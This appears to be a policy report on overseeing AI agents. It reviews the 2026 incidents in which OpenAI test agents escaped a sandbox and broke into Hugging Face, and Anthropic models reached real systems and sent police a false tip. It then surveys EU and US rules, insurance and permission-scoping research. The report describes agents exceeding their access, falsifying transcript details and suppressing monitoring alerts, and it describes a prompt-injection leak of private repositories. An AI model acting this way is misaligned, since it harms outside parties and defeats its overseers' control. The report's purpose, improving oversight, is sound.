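The intruders ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. The report also says the incident did not affect OpenAI's customers.

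All six parts of oversight failed to some degree.

| Part | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Identity | Many agents shared one credential for the service that supplied them with software packages |
| Permission limits | The access agents needed to install packages also let them leave messages, and some agents gained administrator rights |
| Isolation | The sandbox blocked direct internet access, but agents got out through the package service |
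| Activity logs | OpenAI kept transcripts, but agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of those METR evaluated |
| Approval or automated monitoring | OpenAI did not run Auto-review or its monitors of agents' reasoning on these tests |
| Means to stop | Staff could have stopped the tests in June but decided that they did not need to |

METR's findings are the best independent evidence, but its investigation was small. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, and it could redact non-public information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR did not examine how OpenAI had responded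 or check the claims in the company's own report.

### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI's two reports give the following sequence.

1. On 26 May agents first reached the internet through the package service. An internal team noticed some of this activity at around that time.
2. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using an improvised message board, but they advised that the run did not have to stop.
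3. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the package service, OpenAI took the service offline. It fixed some of the flaws and resumed testing two days later.
4. Between 11 and 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face.
5. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer.
6. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own systems started the investigation that linked the attack to its agents a day later.

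OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible nine days after the break-in began and 55 days after the first unapproved internet access. Hugging Face had already found the intrusion by then.

OpenAI says that its current monitors of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim. Even an alert might not have been enough, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue.

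The most important change may be a shift in the burden of proof at OpenAI, which now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Previously, a test continued unless someone decided to stop it. The new rule is a fail-safe default of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

OpenAI also requires monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever it trains or tests models with tools, if those models are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It moved high-risk code into virtual-machine sandboxes and reduced their network access. It shut down the other model, an internal one that had driven most of the attack, and paused some training of models it intended to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It was still developing tools to halt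 any test across the company.

### What Anthropic found in its old transcripts

Nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

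Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, that the search missed and the company found in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. It found no other case as serious.

Logs existed in all four incidents, so the failures were in isolation and monitoring. The January incident went undetected for about seven months because nobody looked at the right transcripts. The same could happen to a customer whose coding agent saves transcripts that no one reads.

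Anthropic has since introduced a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 test runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as it normally did in cybersecurity tests, but has since stopped doing so.

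### A false tip to the police

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four groups of milder incidents from the company's tests and its staff's own use of Claude: running commands on a server with a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction on data, and evading limits on which web pages Claude could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and called the real-world impact minimal.

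Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model came to a page about an unsolved murder and used the police tip form to report that it might have seen someone matching a description, though the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it.

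Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but it had not mentioned forms. Written instructions are a weak permission limit because their author has to think of every harmful action in advance. Monitoring also failed. Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and Anthropic's public report came 83 days after the event.

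Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The company plans to keep it off until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

In its September report, Anthropic considered the misconduct in its hacking tests unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases complicate that argument, because the model that contacted the police had no such instruction and was doing a routine browsing task, though it did far less damage than the models in the hacking tests.

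### Was any of these a major incident?

| Incident | Harm to outsiders | Visibility | Link to missing oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | One customer lost a database and recovered it | The customer publicised it himself | Clear |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Intruders reached 41 servers and took private code and some data | High | Clear |
| Anthropic's hacking tests, disclosed July to September 2026 | Unauthorised access to real systems in four incidents | Moderate, and up to seven months late | Clear |
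| Anthropic's actions on websites, disclosed October 2026 | One false police tip and some minor intrusions | Moderate | Clear |

None of them meets the first criterion. The Hugging Face break-in comes closest, but there is no sign that it injured anyone, caused heavy losses or interrupted a service the public depends on. It was important mainly because it revealed what the agents could do. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", which implies the disaster has not happened yet.

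### A lawsuit and several enquiries

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and sued the company on 16 November. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety and tested dangerous models without the safeguards it gives to customers. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports another allegation, that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give full details.

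Bonta also cited OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If so, monitoring systems, like logs, need protection from the agents they track.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

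The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, though courts can count violations in other ways. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from those he calls risky, which could cost the company much more. These orders would bind only OpenAI, and the suit is mainly about how the company tests models, so a win for the state would not necessarily change what users of other agents get.

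Other authorities are at earlier stages. CBS News reported in October that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, and the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The companies must respond to these demands, but the demands are not findings that anyone broke the law. In early December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps that month. The UK's Information Commissioner has made enquiries and issued a call for evidence. These steps also impose no new duty to oversee agents.

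### Focusing events or false alarms?

The case for calling these incidents focusing events is mostly the speed of the response, which was far faster than Kubernetes's response to the runC flaw. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Within days, AI executives were publicly demanding details, as Fortune (2026) reported, and Hugging Face's chief executive was asking OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its technical report in five weeks. By mid-October, two leading AI companies and a government institute had tightened their testing, and a lawsuit followed in November.

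The incidents also continued, and repeated failures tend to change policy more than single ones do. In several cases in 2026, agents acted outside their limits while nobody was watching. Anthropic's July disclosure may have been a reaction to OpenAI's, though the timing alone does not prove it.

The opposing view is that the incidents did too little visible harm to change the defaults for ordinary users. The victims were mostly technology companies and website operators, and nobody had to replace a bank card. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* observed soon after the attack that few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications.

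Product settings support this view. After the break-in, Claude Code's sandbox was still off by default and Codex's Auto-review was still optional, although OpenAI says Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the test runs it examined. Anthropic made its automated reviewer the default in August, but it had previewed the reviewer before the break-in, so the change would probably have happened anyway.

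The incidents understandably put little pressure on these settings, because most took place in tests where the companies had deliberately removed protections that their products have. OpenAI later found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software it gives customers. That result comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, but if it is roughly right, the break-in is a strong argument for monitoring internal tests and a weaker one for changing what customers get.

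Each company made its fix where its own failure had occurred. Replit's agent failed while a paying customer was using it, so Replit, unlike the others, changed the default for its customers. That incident involved one database, which its owner recovered. An attack by 700 agents, by contrast, led mostly to new rules inside OpenAI.

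## What do laws, standards, buyers and insurers already require of people who run agents?

Very few rules in force in December 2026 require a company to oversee the AI agents it runs. The European Union's duties are the most detailed, but they cover only "high-risk" systems and start in December 2027. The US federal government's advice on agents is voluntary, and the main state laws on advanced AI bind the developers of the most powerful models, not their customers. Banks and lenders already have more obligations, because older rules on access and record-keeping apply to any agent that handles their customers' data.

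### The EU's duties on logs and oversight

The EU's AI Act does not define an agent, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act regulates all AI systems, and that the duties attached to an agent depend on its job, what it does to other systems and whose rights it affects. The Act divides those duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it for work.

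The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems are in *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), and *Article 14* and *Article 26* (both European Commission).

| Article | Who is bound | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Make the system able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace what it did and spot risks |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can monitor it, override its output and stop it |
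| 26 | Deployer | Put competent, trained people with real authority in charge, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months |

A retailer that uses an agent to rank job applicants would have to tell them so and give a trained employee the authority to overrule the ranking. If the retailer had reason to think the agent endangered people's rights, it would have to stop using the agent and inform the supplier and the authorities.

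Under Article 14, a person must be able to stop the system "in a safe state". That takes more design work for an agent than for a chatbot. If someone stops an agent halfway through 200 payments, for example, the company needs to know which have gone out.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy, but it does not require a person to approve every action. The provider can build the oversight into the system or specify what the deployer should do. Nannini and colleagues argue that if an irreversible action, such as a payment or an email to a customer, poses an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, someone must be able to intervene before it happens, not just review it afterwards.

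A legal scholar has warned that the human overseer can become a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for failures that no one in that position could realistically have prevented. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests this danger is real. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would be a named reviewer, a rule for when that person steps in, and a record of what happened when the system misbehaved.

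### New dates and penalties

The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Days before, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The regulation cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

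Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Vendors update agents often, so many may soon lose the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

A company that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Standard Intelligence, a compliance website. Large companies face the higher of the two limits, and small and medium-sized companies face the lower. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, supervises companies that make both a model and the system built on it. The July amendments also let it impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company complies.

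### Which agents are high-risk?

An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its use is on the Act's list, which includes hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness. Nannini and colleagues therefore classify an agent that screens CVs as high-risk. Coding agents and agents that process supplier invoices usually are not, although an invoice agent would become high-risk if it also assessed people's creditworthiness. So the Act's oversight duties would not normally apply to Claude Code or Codex when developers use them to write software.

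General-purpose agents are harder to classify because a customer can use the same product for invoices and job applications. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the whole system as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising promotes them.

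A provider that excludes high-risk uses can pass the duties on to its customers. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that a customer who uses a general tool for a high-risk purpose may take on the provider's obligations. For example, a retailer that used a general office agent to rank job applicants could become responsible for the agent's logging and stop controls, even though the retailer did not write the software and might be unable to change it.

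A company also could not avoid the rules by splitting a task among several agents. According to another law firm, Arthur Cox, the draft treats linked agents as covered when their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. How they treat general-purpose systems matters most for agents. If the strict reading stands, vendors of many mainstream agents will have to build in logs and stop controls or clearly rule out the listed uses.

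### EU rules that reach ordinary agents

Some EU duties apply whether or not an agent is high-risk. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. Data protection law also applies. In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority confirmed in guidance on agents that a company that deploys an agent remains responsible for what the agent does with personal data.

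The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to regulating defaults. It covers standalone software, and Nannini and colleagues consider it the product law that fits agents most naturally. From December 2027, it will require manufacturers, where their risk assessment makes it relevant, to ship products with a secure default configuration and to record internal activity unless the user opts out. But the law is about attacks. As Nannini and colleagues point out, it cannot require that an agent do no harm in normal operation, so it would not apply if an agent paid the same invoice twice without an attacker's involvement.

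### Why permission limits belong outside the model

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to misuse them or alter their behaviour. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider cannot meet this requirement by giving the model instructions, because hidden text can override them.

The provider has to withhold dangerous commands from the model. If an agent's job is to summarise emails, the software connecting it to the mailbox should offer a command for reading messages but none for sending or deleting them. That software should also stop the agent from doing anything its user is not allowed to do, and limit open-ended commands, such as those that can run any code.

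This protects against the model itself as well as attackers. The text used to train a model contains many examples of people evading supervision. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can also reward evasion that helps produce them. A model may therefore get around oversight even when its instructions clearly require it to comply.

No court has tested this reading of the law. Article 15 does not mention permissions, and the EU's technical standard on AI cybersecurity was still a confidential draft when the paper appeared in April 2026. The security argument is strong because the protection does not depend on how the model behaves. If regulators accept this reading, an automated reviewer like the one in Claude Code would probably not be enough on its own, since the reviewer is also a model.

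Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that limits outside the model don't stop an agent from misusing permissions it is supposed to have. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot legally go on sale if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. They describe this as current law, but the duties it depends on will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### NIST's voluntary guidance

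In the United States, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, shortly after asking the public how to secure agents against threats such as prompt injection. That month, in a paper on agent identity and authorisation, Booth and colleagues proposed a project that would adapt existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. Biometric Update reports that the project's aim is to trace each action to the agent that took it and then to the person who delegated the authority.

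Progress since then has consisted mostly of publications. In mid-2026 NCCoE, the NIST centre that would run the project, still called it "potential" in *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* and asked for feedback on its feasibility. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued for a strong identity foundation in August, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October.

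NIST is also drafting "overlays" for agents. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security measures, and adapts them to one kind of system. In August 2025, NIST (2025) proposed overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. A year later it still listed both as proposed, although it had published an outline of the overlay for predictive AI. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments open until 18 December.

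The most practical advice came after the summer's incidents, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They include protecting the monitoring systems themselves, shutting down unwanted activity, checking containment before restarting an agent, and notifying the government. The document uses "super intelligence" for what US agencies used to call AI.

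It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent breaks its operator's controls without instructions from the operator or an attacker. The Hugging Face break-in would count, but not a case where hidden text made an invoice agent send money to a thief, because an attacker directed that agent. Ordinary security guidance would still apply to the invoice case.

None of this guidance carries a penalty. A company that ignored every page of it would not, for that reason alone, break the law.

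### How buyers and auditors make guidance binding

Voluntary guidance becomes binding when someone with power over a company requires it. US federal agencies must already apply NIST's SP 800-53 controls to their own systems, and cloud suppliers must meet versions of them to pass FedRAMP, the government's security approval programme. If NIST finishes its overlays for agents and the government adds them to these requirements, a supplier that ignores them could lose its federal customers.

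A private buyer can also set such requirements in a contract. A hospital could insist that a supplier's agent sign in under its own identity and that the supplier keep the agent's logs for a year. If the supplier agreed but didn't comply, the hospital could end the contract or claim damages. The terms would bind only that supplier, and the hospital would have to check that the supplier was following them.

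Auditors can do some of that checking. Many business customers ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the supplier's controls over areas such as security. No law requires the report, but a supplier without one may lose sales. Auditors ask for evidence that the company regularly reviews who has access to what, and that review includes agents' accounts as well as people's.

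### An audit finding without an attack

In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe a group of agents they built to check the identity of credit applicants at a US consumer lender. Staff and simpler software had handled about 100 cases a day, and a typical case took two or three days. The agents resolved roughly four in five cases on the same day and sent the rest to people.

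The lender's access system was designed for employees with job descriptions and could not restrict a login to one agent's task, so the agents received general-purpose accounts with far more access than they needed. Reviewers found permissions that no job role could justify, and this was an adverse finding even though nobody had attacked the system or misused those permissions. At Capital One, by contrast, an over-broad role became public knowledge only after a thief had used it.

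The lender also found that agents had been using an out-of-date policy, which made them ask some customers for unnecessary checks. The logs recorded the agents' tool calls, but nobody could match them to the decisions they had influenced. The engineers fixed this by attaching a case number to every tool call, which meant changing each tool's interface.

Missing links like these matter because US law already requires a lender that refuses credit to give accurate reasons. If hidden text in a document changed an agent's decision, the reasons in the refusal letter could be false. The lender would then be breaking the law even if it never noticed the attack, and the applicant could sue. To defend itself, the lender would need a record of what led to the refusal.

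Guda and colleagues are reporting on their own system and do not publish its production records, so outsiders cannot check the details. The audit finding is still easy to believe, because access reviewers check whether each permission has a reason, and they don't need evidence of harm to do that.

Financial regulators have been less consistent. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, treated agents as a separate subject for the first time in its 2026 oversight report. It told firms to consider guardrails on what agents can do and reminded them that they are still responsible for decisions influenced by generative AI. FINRA can discipline firms that fail to supervise their business. But US bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their revised guidance on model risk in April 2026, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has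 required financial firms to manage their technology risks since January 2025. Firms must also write some of its requirements into contracts with suppliers, including those that sell agents.

### California, New York and Singapore

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

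The law sets a high threshold for those reports. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that wiped a customer's database would normally meet neither test.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, puts similar duties on similar companies but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's law requires a company that uses an agent to restrict the agent's permissions, keep its logs or approve its actions.

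Singapore addresses those users directly, but only with advice. In its framework, IMDA recommends that organisations limit an agent's access and autonomy before deploying it, make named people accountable, decide which actions need human approval, and keep testing and monitoring afterwards. The framework sets no compliance date and no fine. Organisations in Singapore are still legally responsible for what their agents do, so one that ignored the advice might find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

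### Insurance and certificates

Cyber insurers helped spread two-step login by asking about it before selling a policy. With AI, many insurers have instead begun by limiting coverage. Nannini and colleagues mention that traditional insurers are retreating through broad exclusions, and give the plausible reason that an agent's behaviour can change faster than an insurer can reprice the coverage.

In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An insurer that adopts the broadest one can refuse general liability claims for injury or property damage arising from the technology. The insured company then has to pay for the harm itself. This gives a careful company a reason to prevent harm, although the exclusion doesn't require anyone to oversee an agent, and it does little for victims if the company cannot pay.

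A few specialist insurers sell cover for agents. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, created a certificate called AIUC-1, which combines an outside audit with technical tests of the agent. Anderson worried that a vendor could shop around for a lenient evaluator. An insurer has a better reason to be strict, because it pays the claims if the certificate proves unreliable. Certification is optional unless an insurer or buyer requires it. Nannini and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 30 agent products in which fewer than 10% of developers reported an external safety evaluation.

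International standards bodies offer less that is specific to agents. Companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but the certification covers how an organisation manages AI, not whether a given agent is safe. A draft ISO guide to human oversight is advisory. It is written for systems that present separate results to a human reviewer, so it fits poorly when one agent hands work to several others.

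The EU's July amendments created a category that includes "Agentic AI" for organisations seeking approval to certify high-risk systems. This could eventually produce official expertise in testing agents. But the AI Act lets most providers of systems on its list of sensitive uses assess their own compliance, so an agent used in hiring would not normally need an outside certificate.

### Which parts of oversight are mandatory?

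The clearest legal requirements are for logging, human oversight and a way to stop the system, but they apply only to high-risk systems in the EU, starting in December 2027. Permission limits are already an audit requirement in parts of US finance. No major AI law expressly requires a separate identity or a sandbox for every agent.

| Part | Who has to provide it |
|---|---|
| Identity | US financial firms have to account for every login that reaches customer data, but it need not be unique to one agent |
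| Permission limits | US financial firms, through access reviews. Providers of high-risk systems in the EU from December 2027, if regulators accept Nannini and colleagues' reading |
| Isolation | Nobody by name, although a company might use it to meet a general security duty |
| Activity logs | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems in the EU from December 2027. US lenders already need records that explain a refusal |
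| Approval or automated monitoring | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems in the EU from December 2027, in proportion to the risk |
| Means to stop | Providers of high-risk systems in the EU from December 2027 |

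## Which of the earlier routes could make agent oversight standard before a disaster?

No single route is likely to make all six parts of agent oversight standard before a disaster. Banks and websites could soon require agents to identify themselves, and vendors have good reason to isolate and monitor agents that run on their own servers. Permission limits are the hardest part, because someone has to work out which permissions each task needs.

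### How agents differ from the earlier infrastructure

Chrome can instantly check a website's certificate, but a bank that receives a payment request from an agent has no similar way to check whether anyone supervised the agent. The bank cannot tell whether the customer read the approval prompt or approved it without reading, and the customer's own logs would probably look the same either way.

The right permissions are also harder to define. An Android app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list in advance the permissions it needs. An agent's job changes with each instruction. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The agent should be able to open the issue's page on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and write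 in the comment box, but do nothing else there. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to comment. By then it may have read text from strangers, which could distort any attempt to work out its new permissions. Erasing what it has read would be safer, but the agent would lose its earlier work.

Oversight also makes an agent less useful to the customer if the agent keeps stopping for approval, whereas visitors lose nothing when a website adopts HTTPS. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the same tension in permissions, since more access helps an agent finish its task but least privilege restricts that access.

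Finally, the same company often supplies both the agent and its monitor. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, each sell an agent along with the model that reviews its actions. They know their own models well, but a monitor that blocks too many actions makes their product less attractive. By contrast, browser makers could punish Symantec because they didn't depend on selling its certificates.

### Setting permissions for each task

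In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) show that fixed permissions suit agents poorly. In their example, a coding agent signs in to GitHub with an older type of access token, which lets it use about 40 tools in every repository its user can reach. Sixteen of those tools can make changes. The agent needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. In a reported attack that exploited this kind of access, instructions planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

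A token that could only read the one repository would have prevented the attack. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access. Researchers are therefore trying to set new permissions for each task, as the Singapore Consensus recommends.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that makes three checks before a task starts.

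1. *Role.* A fixed list sets the most that any agent in a given department may have.
2. *Task.* A small language model reads the description of the task and predicts which permissions it needs.
3. *Combinations.* Rules based on company policy forbid certain permissions from going together.

The agent receives only the permissions that pass all three checks. Noyan trained the model on 500 tasks and tested it on another 100, all from an invented company with six departments and 15 possible permissions.

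Compared with giving every agent every permission, the role list alone reduced exposure, weighted by how dangerous each permission is, by 27.9%. Adding the task check raised the reduction to 84.4%, but some of that came from removing permissions the agents needed. In 21% of the 100 test tasks, the system withheld at least one necessary permission, so the task would fail or interrupt the user. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 30%.

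Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, withheld a necessary permission in only 11% of tasks, but it granted more unnecessary ones. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for practical use that required fewer than 10% of tasks to lack a necessary permission and, on average, at least 90% of the permissions granted to be necessary. None of the 12 configurations compared met it.

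Making a model stricter or more lenient may not solve this. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models omitted permissions a task needed and also granted sensitive ones it didn't need.

Delay seems to be a smaller problem. Noyan cites published benchmarks in which Haiku takes 0.6 to 1.0 seconds to begin answering, and models like the small one take between tens and several hundred milliseconds. This check runs once per task, and checking every action would add more delay. But even a full second on each of 200 actions a day would keep the agent, rather than a person, waiting for little more than three minutes.

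The burden on users is harder to predict. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people became significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake. It also found that people's preferences were consistent within a context, so software might learn to answer some permission requests for them.

An attacker could also target the permission system. If planted text changes the task description, Noyan's model will grant whatever permissions the false description seems to require. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate check gets wrong.

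Parkinson and colleagues propose a budget to make an agent use permissions sparingly. The agent would start with very few permissions and gain more temporarily, within bounds set by its owner. Each temporary permission would draw on the budget, with administrative powers using more than writing and writing more than reading. The agent would see how much of the budget a tool would use before choosing it. The researchers cite a test with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents picked an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. An agent has no natural reason to save its budget, so separate software would have to enforce the limit. The researchers have not yet built or tested the system.

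### Harmless permissions that are dangerous together

Even if every decision about an individual permission were correct, an agent could still do harm by combining permitted actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a sensitive file and to send email, and can use the two together to leak the file.

One response is the "Rule of Two", under which an agent should not have all three of the following in one session: text from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside world. Parkinson and colleagues build the rule into their prices for permissions. An agent with one of the three pays 1.5 times the normal price. An agent with two pays three times the normal price and cannot buy the third. Giving a permission back does not reset the count, because the agent may remember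 what it read.

The invoice agent breaks this rule because its job requires it to read emails from strangers, see suppliers' bank details and arrange payments. The company could have a person approve each payment run, or split the work between one agent that reads invoices and another that pays them.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) explains why splitting the work may not be enough. If the first agent writes a file that the second one reads, the first can influence payments it has no permission to make. Another agent might have no access to confidential data but be able to approve someone else's access. Parisel therefore proposes assessing each agent's permissions together with those of every agent it can influence. This mathematical method is for finding risky arrangements and doesn't show how often they cause harm.

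Blanket bans on combinations of permissions can block legitimate work. When Noyan turned off the task check and relied on the other two, the rules on combinations removed only 11.5% to 13.6% of the remaining exposure in three departments, while blocking 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Noyan concludes that such rules need more precise permissions and should apply while the agent is working, when software can check which permissions the agent actually combines.

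### An illustration: 200 actions a day

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, each approval takes ten seconds, and the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour. Approving every action takes about 33 minutes and costs $33.33 a day. A sandbox that leaves ten actions to approve cuts this to 100 seconds and $1.67. If setting up the sandbox and fixing the tools that stop working in it costs another $5 a day, the total is $6.67.

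A safeguard pays for itself when it prevents more loss than it costs. Let *L* be the average daily loss the agent would cause without oversight, *p* the share of that loss the safeguard prevents, and *c* its daily cost. The safeguard pays for itself when *p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently, when *L* > *c* ÷ *p*.

| Arrangement | Daily cost | Share of loss prevented | Pays when the expected loss exceeds |
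|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all 200 actions, reading carefully | $33.33 | 90% | $37 a day |
| Approve all 200 actions, reading as Anthropic's paid testers did | $33.33 | 13.6% | $245 a day |
| Use a sandbox and approve ten actions | $6.67 | 50% | $13 a day |

Only the 13.6% comes from an experiment, and the other figures are assumptions. At 250 working days a year, an expected loss of $13 a day equals one $10,000 accident about every three years.

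Careful approval of everything costs $26.67 a day more than the sandbox and prevents an additional 40% of the expected loss. It is therefore the better choice only if the expected loss exceeds about $67 a day and the reviewer reads all 200 prompts. If the reviewer is no more careful than the testers were, the sandbox is better at any level of loss.

The value of a sandbox depends heavily on the type of agent. It would do much less for the invoice agent. If it prevented only 5% of the loss, it would pay for itself only when the loss exceeded $133 a day.

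The company's decision also depends on who bears the loss. If three-quarters of it fell on other people, the company would count only its own quarter, and the 50% sandbox would not be worth buying until the total expected loss passed $53 a day. Between $13 and $53, the sandbox would benefit society but lose the company money. A route to wider adoption has to close that gap by making the safeguard cheaper, shifting more of the loss onto the company, or refusing agents that lack it.

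### Five possible routes

| Route | Who could act | Part of oversight it suits best | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gatekeeper refuses agents without a measure | Banks, card networks, Cloudflare | Identity | They cannot check supervision, and some refuse all agents |
| A free tool removes the cost | An open-source project backed by AI companies | Isolation | Tools can stop working, and each customer's tasks differ |
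| A large buyer requires it | The US government, large companies | Activity logs and the means to stop | The official standards are unfinished |
| Insurers and courts put a price on its absence | Liability insurers, judges | Approval of costly actions | Insurers cannot easily verify it, and contracts limit liability |
| Vendors adopt it to protect themselves | AI companies and cloud providers | Isolation and automated monitoring | Vendors can pass the loss to customers |

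### Banks and websites as gatekeepers

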